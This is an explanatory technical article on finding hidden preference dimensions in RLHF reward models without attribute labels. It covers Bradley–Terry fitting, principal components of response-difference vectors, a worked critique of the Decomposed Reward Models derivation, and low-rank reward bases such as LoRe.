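# Discovering hidden reward dimensions in preference data without attribute labels

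## Preference comparisons, reward models and hidden dimensions

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human preferences. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the chatbot then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The comparisons record which response won but not why. One reader may have chosen a response for its accuracy, another for its tone or length, and a third may have preferred the other response. Researchers claim that several recent methods recover such dimensions of preference from the choices, without labels for the reasons.

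Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and the other rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from the dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). A person asked who the South African president was. One model gave only Jacob Zuma's name. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and recent sources are worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct and longer, and included a caveat. Any of these could explain the preference, and the label doesn't record which.

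### From a comparison to a score

Nearly all reward models rest on a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73% and a lead of two units gives 88%. Because only the difference enters the formula, adding the same amount to the reward of every response changes no prediction. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore determine rewards only relative to one another.

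In the classical use of the Bradley–Terry rule, each item has its own score, like a player in a tournament. That does not work for text, because almost every response is new. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *LoRe* that the number of possible items is the size of a language model's vocabulary raised to the power of its maximum text length, which is 32,000 to the power of 2,048 at the low end of their range. A reward model therefore has to calculate the score from features of the text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, call this Bradley–Terry regression to distinguish it from the older method of estimating one score per item.

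The features come from a language model. When it processes a prompt and a response, its last hidden layer produces a vector of numbers, the embedding φ(x, y). The embedding has 2,048 numbers in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The reward head is the final linear layer on top, a vector w of the same length:

r(x, y) = wᵀφ(x, y).

In words, multiply each number in the embedding by its weight and add up the results. The difference in reward between the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r is then

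wᵀφ(x, y_c) − wᵀφ(x, y_r) = wᵀz, with z = φ(x, y_c) − φ(x, y_r).

The vector z is the difference vector of the pair, and the model gives the observed choice a probability of σ(wᵀz). Fitting the head means finding the w that makes the observed choices most probable, which is ordinary logistic regression on difference vectors. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that a preference is a direction in embedding space, and that a pair agrees with it when z has a positive dot product with that direction. Any other direction could equally serve as a reward head, so it is possible to look for several axes, each representing one component of preference. Developers usually train the deeper layers of the network together with the head, but much of the work on hidden dimensions freezes those layers and uses the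 embeddings as they are.

Reward models are usually tested on preference pairs that were not used to fit them. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%, and the ceiling is normally below 100% because, under the Bradley–Terry model, even a person with stable tastes sometimes picks the response with the lower reward.

### What one score hides

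Suppose the embedding has only two coordinates, brevity and formality, and two users, Ana and Ben, judge the same pairs. Both mildly like formal prose and give formality a weight of 1. Ana gives brevity a weight of 2, and Ben, who likes long answers, gives it −2.

When two responses differ only by one unit of brevity, Ana picks the shorter one 88% of the time and Ben picks it 12% of the time. In the pooled data each response wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted weight on brevity is zero. When the responses differ only in formality, both users pick the formal one 73% of the time, and the fitted weight is 1. The single reward head is therefore (0, 1), which leaves out brevity, the attribute both users care about most. Its held-out accuracy on the brevity pairs is 50%, whereas a separate reward for each user would reach 88%. The problem remains when most users agree. If three users in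 four share Ana's taste, the pooled weight on brevity is about 0.8, so the model always predicts that the shorter response will win, which is wrong for Ben 88% of the time.

The disagreement is still visible in the difference vectors. Ana's choices on the brevity pairs mostly give z = (1, 0), and Ben's mostly give z = (−1, 0). These vectors cancel in the average but still vary along the brevity coordinate, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most, uses this variation. But users who did not care about length and chose by coin toss would produce the same pooled collection of vectors.

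Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed the general effect of pooling. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives the average probability that people prefer a response to another one from the set. In their example, most users of a chatbot for college applicants come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This greatly harms the few who need the grant and benefits everyone else only slightly, but a comparison records only which option a person prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues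 also show that no method can recover the average utility of every response from such comparisons in all cases, even with unlimited data.

The Borda result is an idealisation because it assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward function that can assign any value to any response. A linear head on a fixed embedding cannot do this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result with a similar caveat. The result still seems sound as a description of the tendency, and it matches the arithmetic for Ana and Ben.

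### Several criteria, or several people

The phrase "hidden dimension" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean one of the criteria that go into a single judgement, as correctness, length and caution do in the South African president example. These criteria would exist even if everyone weighed them the same way. It can also mean a way in which people differ, as Ana and Ben do about brevity. A method may identify the criteria without showing how people differ.

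The HH-RLHF dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022, shows the effect of a hidden criterion that doesn't come from personal taste. In one part of the dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the more harmless one. Merging the parts without recording which comparisons came from which hides the criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested all three on held-out helpfulness pairs. The helpfulness model was 72.6% accurate, the merged model 68.2%, and the harmlessness model 49.5%, which is no better than chance. They also tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one in 3.7% of cases, the merged model in 25.1%, and the helpfulness model in 52.4%.

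They then replaced the single score with a distribution of possible scores for each response, and calculated the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. So pooled, anonymous pairs are at least enough to detect that something is missing. The figure does not identify what is missing, and it would presumably also fall if annotators disagreed or chose carelessly.

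The two meanings require different data. A search for criteria can start from pooled anonymous pairs, because the difference vectors contain every feature on which chosen and rejected responses differ. Making a claim about people requires a record of who made each comparison, and several comparisons from each person. It is then easy to separate Ana and Ben by fitting one logistic regression to her choices and another to his. Real users supply too few comparisons for a regression over thousands of coordinates, so Bose and colleagues learn a small set of reward functions that all users share, called a reward basis, and estimate only a few weights for each person.

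Even when we know who made each comparison, some differences between annotators reflect reliability rather than taste. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability parameter β and multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by it. A careless annotator has a β near zero, which shrinks all of that person's weights by the same factor. No positive β can explain the difference between Ben and Ana, because their weights on formality are equal but their weights on brevity have opposite signs.

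### Why attribute labels are scarce

The direct way to get separate reward dimensions is to have people score each one. For HelpSteer, a public dataset, human annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict each of these scores, and a user who wants short answers can lower the weight on verbosity. Each output of such a model corresponds to an attribute, meaning a quality that people can name. Without attribute labels, a method first has to find the dimensions, and then someone has to work out what they mean.

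Luo and colleagues give two reasons for doing without labels: human annotation of attributes is expensive, and labels written by a GPT model can introduce bias. They measure neither the cost nor the bias, but both reasons are plausible. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) observe that people often find it hard to give a consistent absolute rating and easier to choose between two options. Dataset sizes fit the cost argument. In Dong and colleagues' table, the human-labelled HelpSteer covers 8,592 prompts, while UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 scored responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, covers 63,591. On bias, Bose and colleagues argue that language models used as judges have mostly learned from a single pooled reward, and so favour dominant tastes over those of minorities. If they are right, machine-written labels are least reliable where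 people disagree.

### The datasets

Much of the work on hidden criteria uses one large mixture of public datasets. Luo and colleagues describe it as 550,000 preference pairs, drawn from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and other sources, and credit it to Dong and colleagues. The sources in Dong and colleagues' own table add up to about 849,000 pairs, so the two counts evidently refer to different versions. These are the six largest sources in that table:

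| Source | Who chose | Pairs | Mean length of chosen response (tokens) | Mean length of rejected response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 279.5 | 211.1 |
| UltraInteract | GPT-4 | 161,927 | 396.6 | 416.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 115,396 | 82.2 | 73.6 |
| SHP (Reddit comments) | Humans | 93,301 | 173.6 | 88.8 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 | 427.6 | 400.6 |
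| HelpSteer | Humans | 37,131 | 116.4 | 89.3 |

GPT models labelled about two thirds of the pairs in the table, so an axis extracted from this mixture may reflect GPT-4's labelling patterns as much as any human preference. The chosen response is longer on average in five of the six sources, so length is likely to be part of many difference vectors, whatever the annotators intended. Some of the pairs were derived from attribute scores. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reduced its ratings to one number per response, either an overall score or the average over the aspects, before forming pairs for its reward models.

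Two test sets have categories, which researchers use to check what an axis represents. RewardBench groups its pairs under chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) test set covers preferences that depend on context, and Luo and colleagues use five of its categories: user-friendliness, narrative quality, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour. They kept only categories with more than 80 samples, but 80 is still few, because a measured accuracy of 80% on 80 pairs has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

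PRISM is the main source of data on how preferences differ between people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples representative of the British and American censuses, and linked every rating to a pseudonymous identity and a detailed profile. It concentrates on controversial and value-laden topics, where disagreement should be easiest to find. Community Alignment, from 2025, contains comparisons by annotators in several countries. Reddit TLDR contains about 179,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, by the count in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), and includes an identifier for the worker who made each choice. Its workers judged only summaries, a narrower task than rating responses on PRISM's controversial topics.

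PersonalLLM simulates its users by giving each one a random weighting of the scores from a set of existing reward models. Each user's preferences are therefore a weighted sum of shared reward functions, which is the structure that a reward basis assumes.

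## Principal components of the differences between responses

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to look for several axes in pooled, anonymous preference pairs. It finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on until no dimensions are left. It needs no training. Luo and colleagues apply it to difference vectors and use each resulting direction as a separate reward.

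### An earlier search for wellbeing

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) had already used principal components to look for a scale of human wellbeing in language models. The models it tested are now old and the work is mainly of historical interest, but Luo and colleagues cite it as a sign that the approach can work.

The data came from the utilitarianism part of the ETHICS dataset, which has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. In one pair, somebody eats something that looked sweet and finds it sour, and the two scenarios differ only in whether it is an apple or a capsule of laundry detergent.

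Freire and colleagues rescaled each coordinate of the scenario embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then kept the leading principal components. They used the labels only to fit a logistic regression that predicts which scenario in a pair is more pleasant. With a single component, the regression just has to learn which end of the axis is pleasant and where to put the threshold.

With text-embedding-ada-002, an embedding model from OpenAI, the first component alone gave an accuracy of 73.9%. BERT-large, an older language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on all the training labels, reached 74.6%. The best result with 300 components was 81.84%, but there the labels determine 300 weights rather than just a direction and a threshold.

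The result is striking, but the conditions were favourable. The scenarios in a pair often differ in little except pleasantness, so pleasantness may well be the main thing that varies. Freire and colleagues acknowledge this and count the choice of dataset as a form of supervision. The 73.9% also comes from one of the better pairings of model and prompt, out of 14 models and five prompt wordings. In Microsoft's DeBERTa family, larger models sometimes did worse when only the first component was available. With 300 components, larger models never did worse in any family. So the larger DeBERTa models probably represented pleasantness, but not along the direction of greatest variance.

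They ran PCA on the embeddings of single scenarios and, separately, on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. Using the differences gave slightly better accuracy on average, though they have low confidence in this conclusion. The second method is very close to what Luo and colleagues did with preference data a year later.

### The algorithm

The method of Luo and colleagues is called Decomposed Reward Models. It uses a frozen network whose embeddings have d numbers.

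1. Run both responses of every pair through the network to get the pair's difference vector z.
2. Form the matrix Σ = E[zzᵀ], where E stands for the average over all pairs. Σ is a d × d table, and the entry in row j and column k is the average product of the j-th and k-th coordinates of z. It is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors if their average is zero.
3. Find the eigenvectors of Σ. These are the unit vectors u that Σ stretches or shrinks without turning, so that Σu = su for some number s, the eigenvalue. There are d of them, all at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue equals the average of (uᵀz)², so it measures how far apart the two responses in a pair typically lie along u. Rank the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
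4. Use each eigenvector u as a reward head.
5. Add the reverse of each head, −u, because an eigenvector has no preferred sign.

For Gemma-2B, this gives 2,048 directions and 4,096 reward heads. According to their appendix, Luo and colleagues used 50 directions and their negatives in their experiments, for a total of 100 heads.

The fifth step matters because reversing a head reverses all its predictions. A head that picks the chosen response 30% of the time becomes one that picks it 70% of the time. The eigenvectors do not determine which version to use, so somebody has to look at labelled choices, just as Freire and colleagues needed labels to find the pleasant end of their axis. To build a reward for a particular user, Luo and colleagues weight the heads by how well each one fits a few of that user's choices.

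They also point out that any preference vector w is a weighted sum of the d eigenvectors, but the same is true of the original coordinates of the embedding or any other d orthogonal directions. The case for principal components therefore depends on the first few being better than other directions, either because they predict choices well or because they correspond to distinct preferences. Luo and colleagues try to explain with their derivation why they might be better.

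### From Bradley–Terry training to eigenvectors

They start by assuming that the difference vectors average to zero, which they say normalisation can ensure. They then write down the usual Bradley–Terry objective with a penalty on long vectors:

J(w) = E[log σ(wᵀz)] − λ‖w‖², with λ > 0.

The first term is the average log-probability of the observed choices, and the second keeps w short. Training looks for the w that makes J as large as possible. At that point the gradient is zero:

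E[(1 − σ(wᵀz))z] − 2λw = 0.

When wᵀz is small, the curve 1 − σ(t) is close to a straight line, ½ + ct, where c is a constant. Putting the line in place of the curve gives

½E[z] + cΣw − 2λw = 0.

The first term vanishes because z averages to zero, which leaves

Σw = (2λ/c)w.

This has the form of the eigenvector equation. Luo and colleagues conclude that "under certain conditions" the trained head lines up with an eigenvector of Σ. They describe the relationship between the two procedures as only approximate, because PCA uses no supervision.

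They do not give the value of c, and the argument depends on it. The check that follows is not in their paper. The logistic function has a slope of ¼ at zero, so 1 − σ(t) ≈ ½ − t/4 and c is −¼. The equation then becomes

Σw = −8λw.

No eigenvalue of Σ can be negative, because each one is an average of squares. The only solution is w = 0, a reward head that gives every response the same score.

This result also holds without the straight-line approximation. J has a single maximum because log σ is concave and the penalty makes the whole function strictly concave. The exact gradient at w = 0 is ½E[z], which is zero when the difference vectors average to zero, so the maximum is at w = 0. A Bradley–Terry fit learns from the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, and centring the data removes that difference in every direction.

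Luo and colleagues also state the problem in a second form, in which w must have length 1. This rules out w = 0, and an eigenvector does then solve the approximate problem, which may be the connection they had in mind. But it is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. For small t, log σ(t) ≈ −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8, so on centred data the objective is roughly

−log 2 − ⅛wᵀΣw.

This is largest when the variance along w is smallest, because a confident wrong prediction lowers it more than a confident right one raises it. If the chosen responses do not score higher on average along a direction, the fit is best when the two scores in each pair are close together. Assuming a zero mean therefore leads to the last principal component, whereas the method relies on the first ones.

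Dropping the assumption gives a more useful answer. The term ½E[z] stays in the equation, and solving for w gives

w = ½(¼Σ + 2λI)⁻¹E[z],

where I is the identity matrix. The formula is still an approximation for small score differences, but it shows how the trained head relates to the principal components. Write mᵢ for the average lead of the chosen responses along the i-th eigenvector uᵢ, that is, mᵢ = uᵢᵀE[z]. The trained head then contains uᵢ in the amount

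2mᵢ / (sᵢ + 8λ).

A component gets no weight in the trained head if chosen responses have no average lead along it, however large its variance. If two components have the same lead, the one with the larger variance gets the smaller weight. The trained head coincides with a principal component only if the average difference vector E[z] points along that component. It probably does in the reward models that Luo and colleagues used, but the mathematics of PCA doesn't guarantee it.

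### What the components take from the labels

Suppose someone swaps the chosen and rejected responses in one pair. The difference vector z becomes −z, and

(−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ.

Without centring, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a pair doesn't change the pair's contribution to Σ. A dataset with every label reversed, or with labels assigned by coin toss, therefore has exactly the same Σ as the original. This means the principal components use no preference labels and depend only on which responses were paired.

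Centring does bring the labels in. Write μ for the average difference vector E[z], which changes when labels change. The covariance matrix of the centred vectors is

C = Σ − μμᵀ.

The preference labels affect C only through the term that PCA subtracts when it centres the differences. This subtraction reduces variation along the average preference direction and leaves variation at right angles to it unchanged.

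A small example shows how badly this can turn out. Take four preference pairs with two-dimensional difference vectors:

z = (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 1), (−3, 1).

The second coordinate is positive in every pair, so the reward head (0, 1) predicts all four choices. The first coordinate is positive in two pairs and negative in two, so the head (1, 0) has an accuracy of only 50%. The average squares of the coordinates are 9 and 1, and the cross products cancel, so Σ = diag(9, 1). The mean is (0, 1), so the centred matrix is diag(9, 0). The first principal component is therefore (1, 0) with or without centring. The direction (0, 1) comes last, and its variance after centring is zero. The Bradley–Terry formula instead gives w = (0, 2/(1 + 8λ)), which is a multiple of (0, 1).

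Now let a second person judge the same four pairs and disagree with the first about the second and fourth. The difference vectors become

z = (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1).

Σ is still diag(9, 1) and the first uncentred component is still (1, 0), but now it predicts every choice. Only the person's taste has changed, so the uncentred method succeeds or fails by luck. With centring, the mean is (3, 0), the matrix is diag(0, 1), and the first component is (0, 1), which again predicts choices no better than guessing.

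The order of the components also depends on the scale of the embedding's coordinates. If the second coordinate in the first example were ten times as large, Σ would be diag(9, 100) and the useful direction would come first, even with the same texts and choices. Freire and colleagues reduced this problem by scaling all coordinates to the same variance before the analysis.

Centring can help, however, because the aim is to find dimensions that a single reward misses, and a single trained head already captures much of the average direction of preference. Ana and Ben, for example, agree about formality but have opposite tastes in brevity. Suppose half of their pairs differ by one unit of brevity and half by one unit of formality. Without centring, both coordinates have an average square of 0.5, so PCA could equally return any other pair of perpendicular axes. Both users pick the formal response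 73% of the time, so the chosen response is more formal by an average of 0.23 units over all pairs. Centring subtracts this average and reduces formality's average square to about 0.45, so brevity, the attribute on which they disagree, becomes the first component.

But annotators who chose at random on the brevity pairs would have the same effect as annotators with opposite tastes, because the variance along brevity measures how much the responses differ in brevity, not how much annotators care about it.

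Luo and colleagues report in their appendix that they ran PCA with the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard Python library. According to the documentation, the library's *PCA* function subtracts the mean of each coordinate, does not rescale the coordinates and ignores any supplied labels. A different function, TruncatedSVD, does not subtract the mean. The components are therefore almost certainly centred, although this conclusion is based on the paper's description and the documentation, not the released code. If the reverse of every pair were added before the analysis, the mean would already be zero, so centring would change nothing and the components would not depend on the labels at all.

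### Why the first component still predicts choices

On these arguments alone, the first component could easily have had an accuracy near 50%. In the experiments it did about as well as a trained reward head. Luo and colleagues used embeddings from two open reward models, which they call Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM. For comparison, they trained a single head on each set of embeddings, using the same preference data to which they applied PCA. These are the overall accuracies on the two test sets:

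| Embeddings from | Test set | Trained head | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.735 |
| Gemma-2B-RM | RPR | 0.714 | 0.735 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RewardBench | 0.862 | 0.869 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RPR | 0.853 | 0.839 |

Gaps of a point or less in this table mean little. Luo and colleagues report two different RewardBench scores for the trained Llama head, 0.862 and 0.871, and the first component's 0.869 lies between them. Still, it is remarkable that a direction chosen by variance matches one chosen by fitting labels. In all four rows, the first component also had the highest overall accuracy of the 100 leading heads. Luo and colleagues say this is expected, because the first component is the direction of largest variance and therefore the most informative.

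The examples with four pairs show that the component with the largest variance need not be the most informative, so the first component's accuracy is better explained by the fact that both networks had already learned from preference labels. Each network has a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the Gemma model's page, *Gemma 2B rewardmodel baseline*, the developers trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same dataset that Luo and colleagues later analysed with PCA. With its original head, the model scores 73.7% on RewardBench, so the original head, the retrained head and the first component all score within half a point of one another.

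The Llama model has a similar history. According to its Hugging Face page, the developers added a new linear head to a frozen network and trained the head on a dataset called preference_700K, and the resulting model scores 86.1% on RewardBench. The frozen network came from an earlier reward model that, according to its own Hugging Face page, had also been fine-tuned on preference_700K, so the network still retains what it learned from the labels.

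The effect of that training on the embeddings follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. The gradient of log σ(wᵀz) with respect to z is

(1 − σ(wᵀz))w.

Each training step therefore tends to push the embedding of the chosen response along w and the embedding of the rejected response the opposite way, most strongly for pairs that the model gets wrong. The network cannot move each response separately, because it uses the same weights for all texts. It has to learn which features good responses share, and it spreads responses out along w according to those features. Some pairs end up far apart, some close together and some in the wrong order. These differences between pairs add variance along w, and after enough training w may well be the direction in which difference vectors vary most.

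If so, PCA recovers a direction that supervised training had already built into the embeddings. PCA does not use the labels to compute the first component, but the labels helped shape the vectors it is applied to.

This explanation also has to account for centring. In the example with four pairs, centring left no variation along the useful direction because the chosen response scored higher by exactly the same amount in every pair. Real score differences vary a great deal. Suppose they follow a normal distribution and 73.5% of them are positive, as they would be for a head with that accuracy. Their mean is then about 0.63 standard deviations, and centring removes roughly 28% of the average squared difference along the useful direction. The remaining 72% can easily be enough to keep that direction as the first principal component. A more accurate reward head would lose more, since its mean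 would be larger relative to the spread.

The scores fit this account. For Gemma-2B-RM, the first component scored 0.950 on RewardBench's chat pairs and 0.745 on its safety pairs, and the trained head scored 0.944 and 0.759. Two heads that point in nearly the same direction would produce similar scores in each category, although two different heads could also do so by coincidence. The angle between the first component and the trained head would be a more direct test. Luo and colleagues do not report it, though it takes one line of code to calculate.

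A network not trained as a reward model would be a better test of whether variance alone leads to preference. Luo and colleagues include one, Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google language model trained to follow instructions. They weighted the heads using labelled pairs from each test category and reached 0.830 on RewardBench and 0.796 on RPR, compared with 0.759 and 0.746 for a single trained head. They report gains of 7.8% and 26% over the trained head, but those percentages match their comparison with randomly drawn heads. The relative gains over the trained head are about 9% and 7%.

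These results suggest that the leading components of an ordinary language model together contain useful directions, and that a few labelled pairs are enough to find a good combination. They do not show that any single component tracks preference, because the labels determined the weights. For this model, the paper reports scores only for weighted combinations, not for the first component alone.

The wellbeing experiment gives some reason to think such a component could do well, since nobody had trained text-embedding-ada-002 on the ETHICS labels. But the two responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways, including length, layout and content, whereas the ETHICS scenarios often differ by a few words. The first component of Gemma-2-9b-it could plausibly be length, because response length varies so much in the preference data. If this component nevertheless came close to the trained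 head's 0.759 on RewardBench, that would be good evidence for the interpretation Luo and colleagues favour. A score near 50% would suggest that the first component succeeded in the other two models because of their reward training.

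## Learning a shared set of reward functions from many users

Principal component analysis cannot distinguish users with opposite tastes from users who choose by coin toss. Knowing who made each choice lets us tell them apart, as long as each person makes at least two. Suppose half of all users share Ana's taste and half share Ben's, and everyone judges two pairs of responses, each differing only by one unit of brevity. About 79% will pick the shorter response both times or the longer one both times, compared with 50% of people who toss a coin. This extra consistency is evidence of a dimension on which people differ. A reward basis captures several such dimensions and lets users with few comparisons benefit from everyone else's.

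### From film ratings to comparisons

The method comes from recommender systems. Imagine a matrix P with a row for each of N users and a column for each of M items, where each entry is the reward that a user gets from an item. Most entries are unknown. Low-rank models assume that

P = WR,

where W is an N × K matrix and R is a K × M matrix. Each row of R is one reward function, listing its score for every item, and each row of W contains one user's weights. With 1,000 users, 1,000 items and K = 5, the two smaller matrices have 10,000 entries in total, while P has a million. Somebody who has rated only 20 films can still get predictions for the rest, because other people's ratings have already determined R.

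Koren, Bell and Volinsky used this approach in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, and described it in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009). Weights and scores can both be negative, so a user can dislike what a reward function measures. When they factorised the Netflix ratings, one axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious drama with strong female leads, and another from mainstream films to quirky independent ones. Nobody had labelled the films with these qualities. Koren and colleagues named the axes by looking at which films lay at each end. They warn that some dimensions may be "completely uninterpretable".

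The full model adds three terms to the weighted sum: an overall average, an adjustment for the item and an adjustment for the user. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and Joe gives 0.3 fewer than most people, the prediction is 3.9 before accounting for Joe's particular tastes. When the same user compares two films, the overall average and the user's adjustment cancel, leaving the item adjustments, which are the same for everyone. In a reward model, these correspond to the population direction, the reward direction that all users share.

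Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, analysed the case in which users only compare items. They apply the Bradley–Terry model to each user and favour a low-rank matrix of users' scores for items by penalising its nuclear norm. They make each user's scores sum to zero because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. For a matrix of exact rank K, their bound on the squared error is proportional to Kd log d / n, where d is the average of the numbers of users and items and n is the total number of comparisons. Doubling the rank therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee.

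*Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) shows that, with N users, M items and K shared reward functions, about K(1 + M/N) comparisons from each user are necessary and sufficient, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 1,000 users, 1,000 items and K = 5, that is 10 comparisons per user, whereas the paper's estimate for a user modelled in isolation is about 5,000. This reduction depends on having a reasonable number of users for each item.

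### Low-rank rewards for text

That condition fails for chatbot responses. The matrix R would need a column for every possible prompt and response, far more than there are users. Users in a dataset like PRISM also hold their own conversations, so they rarely judge the same responses. Their rows of P would have almost no observed entries in common.

Bose and colleagues solve this in LoRe by replacing the table R with a function that calculates scores from the embedding. In its simplest form, the reward basis is

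R(x, y) = Aφ(x, y),

where A has K rows, each as long as the embedding. Each row is a reward head, so the basis gives every response K scores. The reward for user i is the weighted sum of these scores:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢᵀAφ(x, y).

This is the same as giving each user a personal reward head, Aᵀwᵢ, that must be a weighted sum of the rows of A. With K = 5 and the 4,096-dimensional embeddings that Bose and colleagues use, LoRe estimates five weights per user instead of 4,096.

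For a preference pair with difference vector z, the model gives user i's observed choice a probability of σ(wᵢᵀAz). Training looks for the matrix A and the user weights that minimise

∑ᵢ (1/nᵢ) ∑ −log σ(wᵢᵀAz),

where the inner sum covers the nᵢ pairs from user i. Dividing by nᵢ gives every user the same influence, however many comparisons they made. The weights must also satisfy a simplex constraint, which means that no weight can be negative and each user's weights must add up to 1.

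The gradient shows how disagreement between users separates the reward functions. Each training step moves row k of A by an amount proportional to

∑ᵢ (wᵢₖ/nᵢ) ∑ (1 − σ(wᵢᵀAz))z.

Users who give function k a large weight therefore influence it most through their choices. Each user's weights also shift towards the functions that best explain that user's choices. If Ana starts with slightly more weight on one function and Ben on another, the first function moves towards rewarding brevity and the second towards rewarding length, which increases the difference between their weights.

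The loss is convex in either A or the weights when the other is fixed, but not in both together, so training can reach different solutions from different starting points. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found random starting points unstable in a similar model, PReF, and start from a matrix decomposition of the observed choices instead. For a new user, LoRe keeps A fixed and fits only the K weights, which is a convex problem.

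Bose and colleagues describe three options for which layers to train:

- Train only A, a linear layer on top of frozen embeddings.
- Replace A with a small neural network, also on top of frozen embeddings. The reward functions can then depend on non-linear combinations of the embedding's coordinates.
- Train a new output layer and also adjust the earlier layers of the language model with LoRA, a technique that adds small trainable matrices to a large network.

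LoRe's experiments use the linear version, which needs the least compute and is the easiest to analyse, but can only find dimensions that the frozen embedding already represents linearly. The other options can find more dimensions but are more likely to overfit. In its own reported results, LoRe predicts held-out choices better than a single pooled reward on PersonalLLM, Reddit TLDR and PRISM.

### A worked example

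With brevity first and formality second, Ana's reward head is (2, 1) and Ben's is (−2, 1). One reward basis with K = 2 that can represent both is

- function 1: (4, 1), which rewards brevity strongly and formality a little
- function 2: (−4, 1), which rewards length strongly and formality a little.

Ana's weights are (0.75, 0.25), since 0.75 × (4, 1) + 0.25 × (−4, 1) = (2, 1). Ben's are (0.25, 0.75).

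They now compare a short, casual response with embedding (0.8, 0.3) and a long, formal one with embedding (0.2, 0.9). Function 1 gives the short response 4 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 3.5, and function 2 gives it −4 × 0.8 + 0.3 = −2.9. Ana's reward for it is therefore 0.75 × 3.5 + 0.25 × (−2.9) = 1.9. The same steps produce the other scores:

| | Short, casual response | Long, formal response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
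| Function 1 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Function 2 | −2.9 | 0.1 | −3.0 |
| Ana's reward | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Ben's reward | −1.3 | 0.5 | −1.8 |

The model predicts that Ana will choose the short response with probability σ(0.6), or 65%, and that Ben will choose it with probability σ(−1.8), or 14%. The earlier pooled reward head, (0, 1), predicts 35% for both.

The model describes both users exactly, but neither function corresponds to a single attribute. Many other pairs of functions, such as (3, 1) and (−3, 1), would give the same predictions if the weights were adjusted to match.

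### What weights that sum to one rule out

At K = 1, the simplex constraint gives every user a weight of 1. All users then have the same reward function, and LoRe reduces to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with one reward head.

If one user's reward head is v and another's is −v, a model with signed weights can represent both users with the single function v, using weights of 1 and −1. The simplex constraint doesn't allow negative weights, so the same two users need two functions, v and −v. A LoRe model with K = 2 may therefore describe only one dimension of taste.

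In fact, a model with K = 2 and simplex weights never describes more than one. Write a₁ and a₂ for the two rows of A, and let t be a user's weight on the first. The user's reward head is

ta₁ + (1 − t)a₂ = a₂ + t(a₁ − a₂),

so all users lie on a straight line between a₂ and a₁. In the example, this line runs from (−4, 1) to (4, 1). Users can differ in how much they value brevity, but all of them give formality a weight of 1. The model cannot represent someone who dislikes formal prose, or someone who chooses completely at random and so has a reward head of (0, 0). Signed weights on the same two functions could represent both.

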